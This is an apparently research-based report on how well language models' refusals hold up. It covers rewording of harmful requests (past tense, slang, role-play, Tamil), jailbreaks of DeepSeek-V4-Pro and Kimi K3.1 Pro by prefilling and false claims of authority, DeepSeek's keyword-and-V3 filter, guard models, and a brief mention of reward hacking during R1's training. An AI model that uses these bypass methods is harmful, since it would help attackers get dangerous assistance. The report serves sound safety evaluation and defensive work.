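The o1-preview result is surprising because the model resisted Cisco's automated jailbreaks better than any other in that test. The two tests used different requests and judges, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can resist one kind of attack and still do badly against another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that the o1 models' answers were often vaguer than other models' and would have been less useful to an attacker.

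Rewording also helped requests get past OpenAI's filter, which screened them before they reached the o1 models. The filter blocked, on average, 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The Spanish team might therefore have had more than 565 prompts blocked if ASTRAL had phrased them more plainly.

### Which rewordings matter

Tense is only one way to vary a request. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 requests on 44 topics, all written as direct instructions, and 20 variations of the whole set, including changes of style, persuasion techniques, ciphers and translations into five languages. The researchers tried each variation of a request once on each of eight models, so repeated tries don't inflate the compliance rates.

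For each variation, the table shows the model's rate on the original instructions plus the reported change. The original rates are high partly because the set includes fairly mild topics, such as legal advice, that many developers are willing to let a model discuss.

| Model | Direct instruction | Question | Slang | Technical terms | Role-play | False claim | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
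| GPT-4o | 30% | 32% | 42% | 49% | 35% | 95% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 15% | 19% | 31% | 20% | 80% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 34% | 44% | 45% | 43% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 17% | 14% | 35% | 18% | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 54% | 56% | 83% | 97% | 89% | 18% |

Rewording requests in technical terms made all eight models more compliant, by 8 to 19 percentage points. This was also among the styles the distilled R1 handled worst, so the weakness seems fairly general. Turning an instruction into a question changed little for most models, and six of the eight complied slightly less often. Role-play barely affected GPT-4o or Gemma but raised Mistral 7B's compliance rate by 30 points. The distilled R1 also handled role-play poorly, but without a plain-request baseline, we can't tell how much of that was due to the role-play.

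Persuasion had a far larger effect than style. For GPT-4o, the five persuasion techniques raised compliance by 52 to 65 points. If all five are about equally powerful, a test in which every prompt contains one will show little difference between them, which would explain the Spanish team's puzzling result.

Persuasion is hard to describe as mild rewording, however. Someone who uses slang may simply talk that way, but someone who invents an official endorsement for a harmful request is trying to get around a refusal, which is much closer to a jailbreak. Averaging both into one "rewording" score would hide whether a model complies with harmful requests when ordinary users phrase them differently or only when users try to deceive it.

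The Tamil column shows that refusals can vary widely across languages. GPT-4o complied about as often in Tamil as in English, while Llama 3 70B complied twice as often and Gemma 7B four times as often. Mistral 7B complied much less often, apparently because it didn't know Tamil well enough to help. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect with ciphers, which most models failed to decode. Their judge counted the resulting nonsense as refusal, so a low compliance rate can also mean that the model didn't understand the request.

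Newer models still show some of these patterns. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a rerun of the *SORRY-Bench* variations on a Qwen3.5 model from Alibaba. Compared with the original requests, the model complied more often with slang versions (21.8%) and less often with role-play versions (16.1%). Translation into French or Chinese made little difference, but the model complied with 34.7% of requests in Tamil.

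The most recent results for open-weight models on requests reworded in another tense come from AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Its records use garak, a program that scans language models for known weaknesses. Garak's tense tests derive from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's work. Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, an earlier model from Moonshot, passed 173 of 256 future-tense trials (67.6%), and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, passed 190 (74.2%).

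The past-tense scores are much lower. According to AVID's records, Mistral-Small-24B passed 50 of 256 trials (19.5%), Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B passed 46, and Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct passed 39. These scores may overstate the problem because the detector searches for stock phrases that usually open a refusal, so it counts a harmless history lesson without one as a failure. The records also give no rate for plain requests and cover different models in the two tenses, so they can't show how much the tense mattered.

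No published study appears to have tested whether R1 refuses requests reworded in another tense. The only evidence on how R1 handles mild rewording is therefore the Spanish team's test, which used a distilled model and did not include the plainly worded requests for comparison.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

R1 gave harmful answers to many plain requests, so testers hardly needed to reword them. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), however, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a successor to R1, on requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every request they made directly.

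That is a large improvement on R1, which gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the Montreal team's plain requests in the comparable categories. The requests and judges differed, but those differences can hardly explain a fall to zero.

The FAR.AI researchers then tried three kinds of attack, and V4-Pro gave way almost completely to each of them.

| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
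| Jailbreak already public for an older DeepSeek model | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling, which writes the start of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Success rates for individual subjects ranged from 98% to 100%. The answers were also specific, unlike many that the o1 models had given to past-tense requests. The jailbroken model performed nearly as well as it normally did on tests of biology, chemistry and coding.

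Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official API rather than on a self-hosted copy without a filter. Any screening DeepSeek applied to that API did not stop the attacks, but it could have contributed to the perfect score on plain requests. The model might therefore refuse slightly less often when run from the downloaded weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern six months later. Moonshot introduced it in October 2026 as its most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Within about two weeks, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with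 chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used prefilling. They used the same short text for every request, whereas Cisco's program had to search for a new wording each time it attacked R1.

Neither model shows much progress against jailbreaks since Cisco reported a 100% attack success rate. Both now refuse a plain request but answer it when the user applies a jailbreak copied from social media.

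Some API-served models hold up better under attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compared four API-served models by estimating what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less, and the costs across the four models differed by more than a factor of 100.

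FAR.AI did not report testing V4-Pro or K3.1 Pro with mild rewording, such as slang, jargon or the past tense. A false claim of authority and a prefilled answer are deliberate attacks, so those results don't show how either model would respond to gentler changes. A model that fails under attack won't necessarily fail under mild rewording, because the earlier results don't support a simple ranking of methods by strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 53% of requests in the past tense and only 5% in the future tense, and few people would have guessed beforehand that the past tense would be more effective.

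### Why a refusal may not carry over

Safety training can't cover every phrasing of every harmful request, so developers rely on the model to generalise from the examples it was trained on to similar requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this works poorly for the past tense because the training examples contain few harmful requests phrased that way. Researchers call this kind of failure mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model has learned to answer a wider range of phrasings than it has learned to refuse.

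"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" reports an attempt to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from answering harmful requests reworded in the past tense. The fine-tuning data combined ordinary conversations with 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When refusals made up 5% of this mixture, the success rate of past-tense rewording on 50 other harmful requests fell from 74% to 0%. Those requests were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have learned more than a list of requests to refuse.

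This repair made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse too much, raising its refusal rate on a set of harmless requests about sensitive topics from 3% to 22%. A lighter mixture with 2% refusals limited this over-refusal to 6%, but the attack still worked 24% of the time. The researchers expect that more data would improve the trade-off. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5 to refuse similarly cut its compliance with the reworded requests in *PsychoSafe* from 25.4% to 0.0%, but this is an improvement only if the model still answers harmless questions.

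Patches for one attack also seem to do little against others. One older method adds a string of odd characters to a request. Other researchers had created such strings using a different model, and they worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to GPT-4o. When requests were reworded in the past tense instead, the same judge rated the attack successful on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of those to GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently dealt with the strings, but GPT-4o was more vulnerable to the change of tense than the older model.

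Unfamiliar phrasing can't be the whole explanation, however. In successful attacks on the o1 models, the reasoning summaries often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history. This misjudgment could also explain why the future tense usually works less well. Another possible explanation is that the training data contains more harmful requests about the future, and the experiments don't show which is correct.

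Answering the reworded request can also be reasonable. People have many good reasons to ask how crimes were committed in the past, and a question about the past is not always the same request in different words. If the answer explains what happened without giving usable instructions, marking it as harmful overstates the problem. The stricter judge's 65% for GPT-4o may be closer to the true rate of harmful answers than the 88%.

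Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusals carry over between languages because models represent the same idea similarly in each, whereas they have to represent different tenses differently. The *SORRY-Bench* results fit this explanation fairly well for French and Chinese but badly for Tamil, where Llama 3 and Gemma understood the requests well enough to help but refused far less often than in English.

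Deliberate attacks probably need a different explanation. Developers train a model both to follow instructions helpfully and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. A false claim of authority gives the model a reason to defer to the user. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, works because the model generates each token to fit the text before it. If that text already agrees to the request, the natural continuation is to comply, and most refusals in training probably come at the very start of an answer. Training a model to recognise harmful requests in more tenses and dialects would do little to prevent these attacks. FAR.AI's tests are consistent with this explanation but weren't designed to check it.

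The public jailbreak that worked on V4-Pro is harder to excuse as a failure to generalise, because its text had circulated on social media since the release of DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek could have included it in V4-Pro's safety training, but it worked on the new model unchanged. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards failed to address it.

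## How much of the gap closes when DeepSeek-R1 is given a filter?

In DeepSeek's own tests, the filter closes the whole gap. A later version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, includes a safety report that compares the same weights with and without the filter on DeepSeek's official services. With the filter, R1 gave a smaller share of unsafe answers than OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether or not the questions came with a jailbreak.

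That is good evidence that a filter can make up for R1's weak refusals, but much weaker evidence that the missing filter caused the gap, because DeepSeek tested o1 and Claude with their companies' filters on.

### How DeepSeek's filter works

After each turn, a program compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in risky conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, along with instructions to act as a "content safety manager". V3 writes a short analysis and then lists which of 11 written standards the answer violates, or returns −1 if it violates none. The system uses this verdict to decide whether to retract the answer.

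The standards cover far more than dangerous help. One forbids advice on weapons, drugs, hacking and fraud, the subjects of most refusal tests. Others forbid profanity, predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes, instructions for getting around network restrictions, and promises to send emails that the assistant can't send. Another requires answers to comply with local laws and policies. Under the first standard, V3 must watch for jailbreaks and count harmful content as a violation even when a disclaimer comes with it.

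V3 reviews R1's answer only if the user's message contains a word on DeepSeek's keyword list, so harmful requests that contain none of those words skip the review. DeepSeek hasn't published the list or said what share of conversations the keyword check flags.

The filter can also act too late. Journalists at DW, the German broadcaster, watched DeepSeek's chatbot finish an answer to a political question, delete it seconds later and write "Let's talk about something else." *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also describes filters in the official app that interrupt or overwrite answers. If a filter deletes dangerous instructions in the same way, the user may already have read them. DeepSeek would still count that answer as a rejection in its tests.

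### The same weights with and without the filter

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. DeepSeek reports HarmBench results as safety scores (with the chain of thought visible, 35.0 for R1 alone and 89.3 with the filter), so the table shows 100 minus each score. The share removed is the drop in the unsafe rate divided by the rate without the filter.

| Test | R1 alone | R1 with filter | Share removed | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
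|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 in-house questions, asked plainly | 25.2% | 8.5% | 66% | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| In-house questions with a jailbreak | 85.9% | 4.3% | 95% | 12.1% | 26.2% |
| HarmBench, chain of thought visible | 65.0% | 10.7% | 84% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| HarmBench, chain of thought hidden | 42.0% | 3.7% | 91% | 16.0% | 16.7% |

Filtered R1 gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak than without one, probably because jailbreak text is conspicuous. It gives the keyword check more to match, and the standards given to V3 include looking for it. A plain question about discrimination at work, for example, may contain no listed word.

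The results by subject fit this explanation. On plain questions about illegal behaviour, the filter cut R1's unsafe rate from 28.9% to 6.6%, a 77% reduction. On discrimination, it cut the rate from 19.7% to 9.1%, a 54% reduction. Words for drugs and weapons are presumably easier to list than the words people use to express prejudice.

DeepSeek applied the same filter to V3, whose unsafe rate fell from 17.6% to 5.3% on plain questions and from 36.4% to 2.3% under jailbreaks. V3's HarmBench safety score rose from 67.0 to 96.0. Under jailbreaks, R1 did far worse than V3 without the filter, but with it their unsafe rates were only two percentage points apart, so testing only the filtered versions would hide most of the difference between the models.

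DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages, for a total of 9,330. A safe answer earned full marks, a rejection 80%, and an unsafe answer zero. R1 scored 74.2% alone and 85.9% with the filter, while Claude scored 88.3%, so the filter closed 83% of the gap between R1 and Claude. Under the same scoring, R1's English and Chinese results come to 73.7% without the filter and 86.0% with it. The filter therefore seems to work about as well across the 50 languages as in English and Chinese, which is surprising because it starts with a keyword list.

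### What the filter costs

The filter can block R1's answers but can't improve them. With the filter, R1's rejection rate rose from 5.6% to 27.3% on plain questions and from 1.9% to 87.3% under jailbreaks.

Most of these rejections replaced unsafe answers, but some replaced acceptable ones. On plain questions, rejections rose by 21.7 percentage points while unsafe answers fell by 16.7. The other 5 points came from answers the judge would have called safe, so nearly a quarter of the new rejections were unnecessary by DeepSeek's own standard. Under jailbreaks, only about 4% of the new rejections were unnecessary.

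Claude gave safe answers to 85.7% of the plain questions and rejected 3.6%. R1 gave safe answers to 69.2% alone and 64.2% with the filter. The filter brought R1's rate of unsafe answers from above Claude's to below it, but widened the gap in safe, useful answers from 16.5 to 21.5 percentage points.

The 87.3% is not a concern in itself, since refusing a jailbroken harmful question is usually the right response. How often the filter rejects harmless questions matters more to users, and DeepSeek doesn't report a before-and-after figure for that. One of its six public benchmarks, XSTest, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, but only HarmBench has separate scores for R1 with and without the filter.

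### Does the missing filter explain the gap?

Suppose r is R1's unsafe rate without a filter, o is o1's rate without a filter, and o_f is o1's rate as OpenAI serves it. The gap that testers see is

r − o_f = (r − o) + (o − o_f)

The first bracket is the difference between the models, and the second is the effect of OpenAI's filter. Under jailbreaks, DeepSeek measured 85.9% for r and 12.1% for o_f, so the brackets add up to 73.8 points. Nobody outside OpenAI knows o, the rate at which o1 alone would give unsafe answers. The difference between the models accounts for about 66 of those points if o is 20%, and about 6 if o is 80%.

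DeepSeek presumes that a strict filter caused o1's high rejection rate, which reached 79.8% under jailbreaks. That may be right, but o1 could also have refused many of the questions itself. The same uncertainty affects *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, where OpenAI's service blocked 565 prompts.

For the same reason, DeepSeek is too generous in concluding that R1's built-in safety is moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That conclusion holds for plain questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time. But under jailbreaks, GPT-4o's rate was 30.4% and R1's was 85.9%. A filter may have helped GPT-4o, but we can't assume it would have done as badly as R1 without one.

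### How far to trust DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek wrote the in-house questions, built the filter and ran the test. It had an obvious interest in showing that its service was safe, but less reason to exaggerate how badly R1 does without the filter, so the 85.9% figure is more believable than the 4.3%.

GPT-4o judged the answers, and DeepSeek says GPT-4o's labels agreed with human ones in more than 95% of a sample. An error rate of up to 5% can't explain a fall of more than 80 points, but it does make the exact value of 4.3% doubtful, along with filtered R1's narrow lead over o1 on plain questions (8.5% against 9.0%).

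A bigger weakness is that the attacks were fixed in advance. DeepSeek randomly attached jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 templates and did not adapt them after a rejection, whereas a real attacker would. If DeepSeek's engineers knew the templates when they wrote the keyword list, the test was even easier to pass.

FAR.AI's later attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API almost always succeeded. If that API has the same filter as DeepSeek's chatbot, this gives some reason to doubt how much the filter helps. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats the chatbot and API as equivalent, but based only on informal trials, and it studies social issues rather than weapons or malware.

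DeepSeek's claim that R1 did poorly on HarmBench because it fails to refuse requests for copyrighted text is only partly convincing. HarmBench has 100 copyright prompts. DeepSeek's HarmBench scores are all consistent with a test of 300 prompts, which would mean that R1 without a filter gave 195 unsafe answers with its chain of thought visible. Even if R1 failed every copyright prompt, it would also have failed 95 of the other 200, or 26 with the chain of thought hidden. Copyright could therefore account for most of the failures in R1's final answers, but for little more than half when the chain of thought is counted too.

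### Tests by other people

No outside team appears to have tested R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter. An outsider could rebuild part of the filter because V3's weights and the review instructions are public, but would have to guess the keyword list.

The closest independent test on a DeepSeek model is *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which gave malicious instructions to an embodied agent, such as a robot, controlled by DeepSeek-V3.2. Without a guardrail, 41.9% of the instructions led to the harmful outcome. Every guardrail tested lowered that rate, and the best one, RoboSafe, cut it to 15.1%, a 64% reduction. That is similar to the 66% reduction DeepSeek reports for plain questions, though filtering robot actions is very different from filtering chat answers. GPT-4o's rate without a guardrail was higher, at 47.7%, so V3.2 had no gap to close in this test.

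*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), published under the name Anzen Research, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which has a filter, and on another company's service, which had none. K3 is an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026.

| | Moonshot, with filter | Other host, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | On | Off |
| Refused unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused harmless prompts | 70% | 4.0% |

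If the filter caused the whole difference, it stopped most of the unsafe prompts that K3 would otherwise have answered, but it also blocked far too many harmless ones. A service that refuses 70% of harmless prompts in a test like this would be useless for many legitimate purposes.

This comparison can't show how much effect the filter had, because reasoning was on at one host and off at the other. K3's score on an honesty test also fell from 0.94 to 0.51 between the two hosts, and a filter is unlikely to have caused that. Hosts can also differ in context length and in how heavily they compress the weights, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026).

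Agarwal has separate evidence that the filter caused most of the harmless refusals. Moonshot's service returned an empty response to most of the harmless prompts in the refusal test and to 93.1% of harmless questions from a biology test, whereas a model normally writes something when it refuses. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the audit's appendix gives a different pair of figures for the refusal test and doesn't explain how they relate.

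### What a self-hoster can add

DeepSeek recommends that anyone who builds a service on R1 add a similar filter. Copying DeepSeek's own would be expensive, because V3 is as large as R1. Most self-hosters would use a guard model, a much smaller language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026) lists downloadable guards with 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters. An eight-billion-parameter guard adds about 1% to the size of the full R1, but it doubles the memory needed to run a distilled model of the same size on a laptop. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), which put several guards around a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, found that guards can reduce harmful answers but use a lot of extra memory.

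Meta's Llama Guard, which dates from 2023, is the oldest family on the list. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which operators treat as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Qwen3Guard's training data includes answers from R1 and its distilled versions, which should help with long chains of thought.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares guards by F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags). The formula is 2PR/(P + R). On chains of thought and answers from reasoning models, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 84.0, Llama Guard 3 scored 72.0 and the newer Llama Guard 4 scored 59.3. Averaged over English prompt benchmarks, the scores were 90.0, 79.4 and 75.9, in the same order. That average overstates Qwen3Guard's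 performance because it uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark, and an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes a policy and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it, much as V3 does with DeepSeek's 11 standards. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 score of 82.9 for both sizes on an older moderation dataset. On a harder test, which required judging each text correctly under several policies at once, the larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning is slow and expensive. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its own reasoning model should check, a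 design close to DeepSeek's.

### How well guard models work

An independent test gave less flattering results. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guards on 935 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 510 harmless ones. These are six of them:

| Guard model | Developer | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
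|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | 82.0% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | Allen AI | 78.0% | 8.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | IBM | 77.1% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Meta | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Google | 32.2% | 4.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | 21.8% | 2.7% |

Llama Guard 3 seems to recognise harmful requests when they are stated plainly but miss them when they are disguised. That would explain why its figure is 21.8% on Young's prompts, most of which are disguised, while Alibaba's report gives it an F1 score of 99.0 on the plainly worded HarmBench prompts. The guards in Young's test also saw only the prompt, whereas DeepSeek's filter reads R1's answer, where the harm is harder to hide.

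Young's main warning is that guards do worse on new prompts than on published ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 that Young wrote for the study. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the public set includes 500 harmless prompts and the new one only ten. But Qwen3Guard also did worse on harmful prompts alone, catching about 90% of the public ones and 29% to 36% of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B caught similar shares of harmful prompts in both sets, 21% to 22% of the public ones and 19% to 27% of the new ones. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8% almost entirely because the new set has so few harmless prompts.

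Because the new prompts use professional settings and avoid openly harmful words, some could pass for legitimate questions, and a guard isn't always wrong to allow them. Two of the ten guards failed more clearly by sometimes answering the harmful request instead of classifying it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports another clear failure, in which adding one harmless, irrelevant document to the text can change a guard's classification.

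Even a low over-refusal rate can block many harmless requests when most traffic is harmless. Suppose a company's R1 service gets 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. At Young's rates, Qwen3Guard would catch 82 of the harmful requests and block about 8,800 harmless ones, or 107 for each harmful request it stopped. This is a good reason to start with a check that takes little compute, then run a more careful one before blocking anything. The over-refusal rate also depends on the setting. In the embodied-agent test, Llama Guard wrongly blocked only 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked the text of the instructions.

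Guards are most useful when they also steer the model towards a safe answer instead of only blocking unsafe ones. Alibaba's researchers had a version of Qwen3Guard check each token as a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote its answer. When the guard flagged something, the system went back and steered the model towards a safer continuation, trying up to five times. On a set of mostly jailbroken prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7% with reasoning off, and from 43.8% to 72.0% with it on. Answer quality, as scored by a larger Qwen model, also rose. The smaller gain with reasoning on suggests that a model like R1 is harder to filter than a non-reasoning model. Its long, informal chain of thought gives the guard more text in which to miss something.

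### Who a filter restrains

A university that runs R1 for its students can put a guard model on its server. The students can't remove it, because they only send requests and read what comes back. For them, R1 is in effect an API-served model, and the university decides how strict the guard model is.

The university's administrators can switch the guard off at any time, and a fraudster who downloads R1 has no reason to install one. Better guard models therefore make R1 safer as a service, but not when someone runs the weights without a guard.

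A guard can protect a downloaded model if the developer uses it during training. Alibaba's researchers also used Qwen3Guard to reward Qwen3-4B for safe answers. When the reward counted only safety, 99.7% of the model's answers were safe, but with reasoning off it refused 96.6% of requests. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, 86.5% of its answers were safe and it refused only 5.3% of requests. The live filter achieved about the same level of safety, but the trained behaviour is in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it. An operator can still train it away, as independent groups have done with some of R1's political refusals, but that takes more work than leaving out a filter.

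## How much safety training did DeepSeek-R1 receive, and how much would it have needed?

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for safe answers, so the common claim that R1 had no safety training is wrong. But the reward applied only in the last 400 steps of a long training process, and harmful questions made up a small part of the training data. Other researchers later used as few as 1,000 examples to teach R1's distilled models to refuse nearly every plain harmful request. The retrained models also refused many harmless questions, and jailbreaks still worked on some of them.

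### Where safety came into R1's training

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that could predict text but had no training in following instructions or refusing them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes five stages.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps, with rewards for correct answers and the right format | None |
| First fine-tuning | Trained V3-Base on thousands of readable chains of thought, adapted from R1-Zero's | None described |
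| Reasoning reinforcement learning | Used similar rewards, plus one for keeping to a single language | None described |
| Second fine-tuning | Trained V3-Base on 804,745 examples | Unclear |
| Final reinforcement learning | Ran 1,700 steps on reasoning and general questions | A reward for safe answers in the last 400 steps |

R1 learned from the outputs of R1-Zero, a separate model, but did not start from its weights. DeepSeek also restarted from V3-Base for the second fine-tuning, so anything the intermediate model had learned reached R1 only through the fine-tuning examples.

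About three quarters of those 804,745 examples are maths and code. Another 177,812 cover general tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. V3 refuses some harmful requests, so this data probably contained refusals, but the paper gives no count of them.

DeepSeek clearly trained for safety in the final stage. It collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses and had each response labelled safe or unsafe. It used these to train a safety reward model, which scores each response on its own rather than comparing it with another. The score covers both the chain of thought and the answer, whereas DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness scores only the answer.

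DeepSeek had 12,000 harmlessness questions for this stage, or 7% to 8% of all its reinforcement-learning questions, but R1 probably trained on only a fraction of them. DeepSeek kept most settings from the earlier reinforcement learning, which used 32 questions per step. At that rate, the last 400 steps would have used 400 × 32 = 12,800 questions in total. If harmlessness questions were sampled in proportion to their number, R1 trained on about 1,000 of them. If those steps used only general questions, the figure is closer to 2,000.

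The reward only separated safe responses from unsafe ones, so it didn't specifically teach refusal. This may partly explain why R1 refused so few of DeepSeek's in-house questions when it ran without a filter.

DeepSeek had a technical reason to keep this part of the training short. A model trained for long against another model's scores can learn to exploit that model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this with its helpfulness reward, which kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell. This is a good reason not to run many more steps of this kind of training, but it isn't a reason to avoid adding more refusals to the 804,745 examples.

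DeepSeek's paper doesn't report safety scores from before and after the final stage, so the effect of the safety reward is hard to measure. In the January 2025 version, DeepSeek wrote that safety training had made R1 refuse some questions on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The later version's scores fit that account, with accuracy in the final stage falling from 66.9% to 63.7% on the Chinese test and rising from 24.9% to 30.1% on the English SimpleQA. However, wrong answers could also have caused the fall, and the Chinese score had changed by more than that between earlier stages. If refusals were the cause, some may have been political, since *R1dacted* documents such refusals in the downloaded model.

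The remark by Marjanović and colleagues that R1 lacked "extensive" safety training is therefore fair, but dropping the word "extensive" makes it false.

### What the distilled models missed

DeepSeek did not use the safety reward to train the six distilled models, because it made them by fine-tuning alone. It fine-tuned the original Qwen and Llama models on the same roughly 800,000 examples, going through the set two or three times.

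For five of the six models, this fine-tuning had little refusal training from Alibaba or Meta to erase. DeepSeek built those five on base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Only the 70-billion-parameter model started from a version that Meta had already trained for safety, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

Fine-tuning on R1's outputs weakened the safety training that model inherited from Meta's Llama but did not remove it. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare the distilled model's answers to harmful prompts with Llama's, using 350 pairs selected with a safety classifier. Llama's answer was safer in 45.7% of the pairs and the distilled model's in 32.3%. The distilled model did better than a base version of Llama with no safety training in 76.6%.

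For the other five distilled models, the closest comparison is with the Instruct versions that Alibaba and Meta made from similar base models. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested both groups on four sets of harmful prompts. The Instruct models gave safe answers 81% to 88% of the time, and the distilled models did so 36% to 68% of the time. Most of that difference comes from training the distilled models never received, rather than from safety behavior they lost.

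They also did much worse than the full R1 on plain harmful requests. The table gives the share of safe responses that Jiang and colleagues measured on StrongREJECT, a set of plain harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| Distilled, 7B | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| Distilled, 8B | 46.6% | 48.8% |
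| Distilled, 14B | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| Distilled, 32B | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Distilled, 70B | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| Full R1 | 84.7% | 62.8% |

The full R1 scores almost 30 points higher than the best distilled model on plain requests, but slightly lower on jailbreaks. The final training stage may have helped R1 with plain requests and done little against jailbreaks. But the full R1 is also far larger than the distilled models, and among those, safety improved with size. The researchers took R1's settings from DeepSeek's API, and if they also got its answers there, a filter may have raised its scores.

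The people most likely to run R1 on a laptop were therefore using the versions that refused least. The Spanish team that compared R1 with o3-mini tested the 70B model, the safest of the six, so its 12% unsafe rate probably understates the rate for the smaller ones.

### Teaching a model the policy itself

A month before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI published a more direct way to train a reasoning model for safety. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that ordinary safety training has two weaknesses. The model has to respond at once, with no time to think through a difficult case, and it has to work out the rules from labelled examples because nobody shows it the rules. OpenAI's method has four steps:

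1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Give the model harmful and borderline prompts together with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy, and have it reason about the policy before answering. A reward model that can see the policy filters out poor responses.
3. Remove the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The model now has to recall the policy and apply it without seeing it.
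4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scores the answers against the policy.

People don't have to write or label the answers. In OpenAI's main example, a user encodes a request for payment methods the police can't trace and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies the trick, works through the policy and refuses.

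OpenAI reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks from StrongREJECT without refusing more harmless questions. It also reported near-perfect scores on many of its hardest safety tests, and good results on kinds of prompts not in the training data. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model. The o1 models still had gaps, as the past-tense experiments showed.

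DeepSeek's approach was closer to ordinary safety training. DeepSeek used its guidelines to judge which responses were safe, but the paper doesn't describe any step in which R1 learned the guidelines themselves.

### Three attempts at repair

Between February and April 2025, three academic teams tried to add the missing safety training to the distilled models. All three used R1 or one of its distilled models to generate examples that included a chain of thought, then fine-tuned on those examples.

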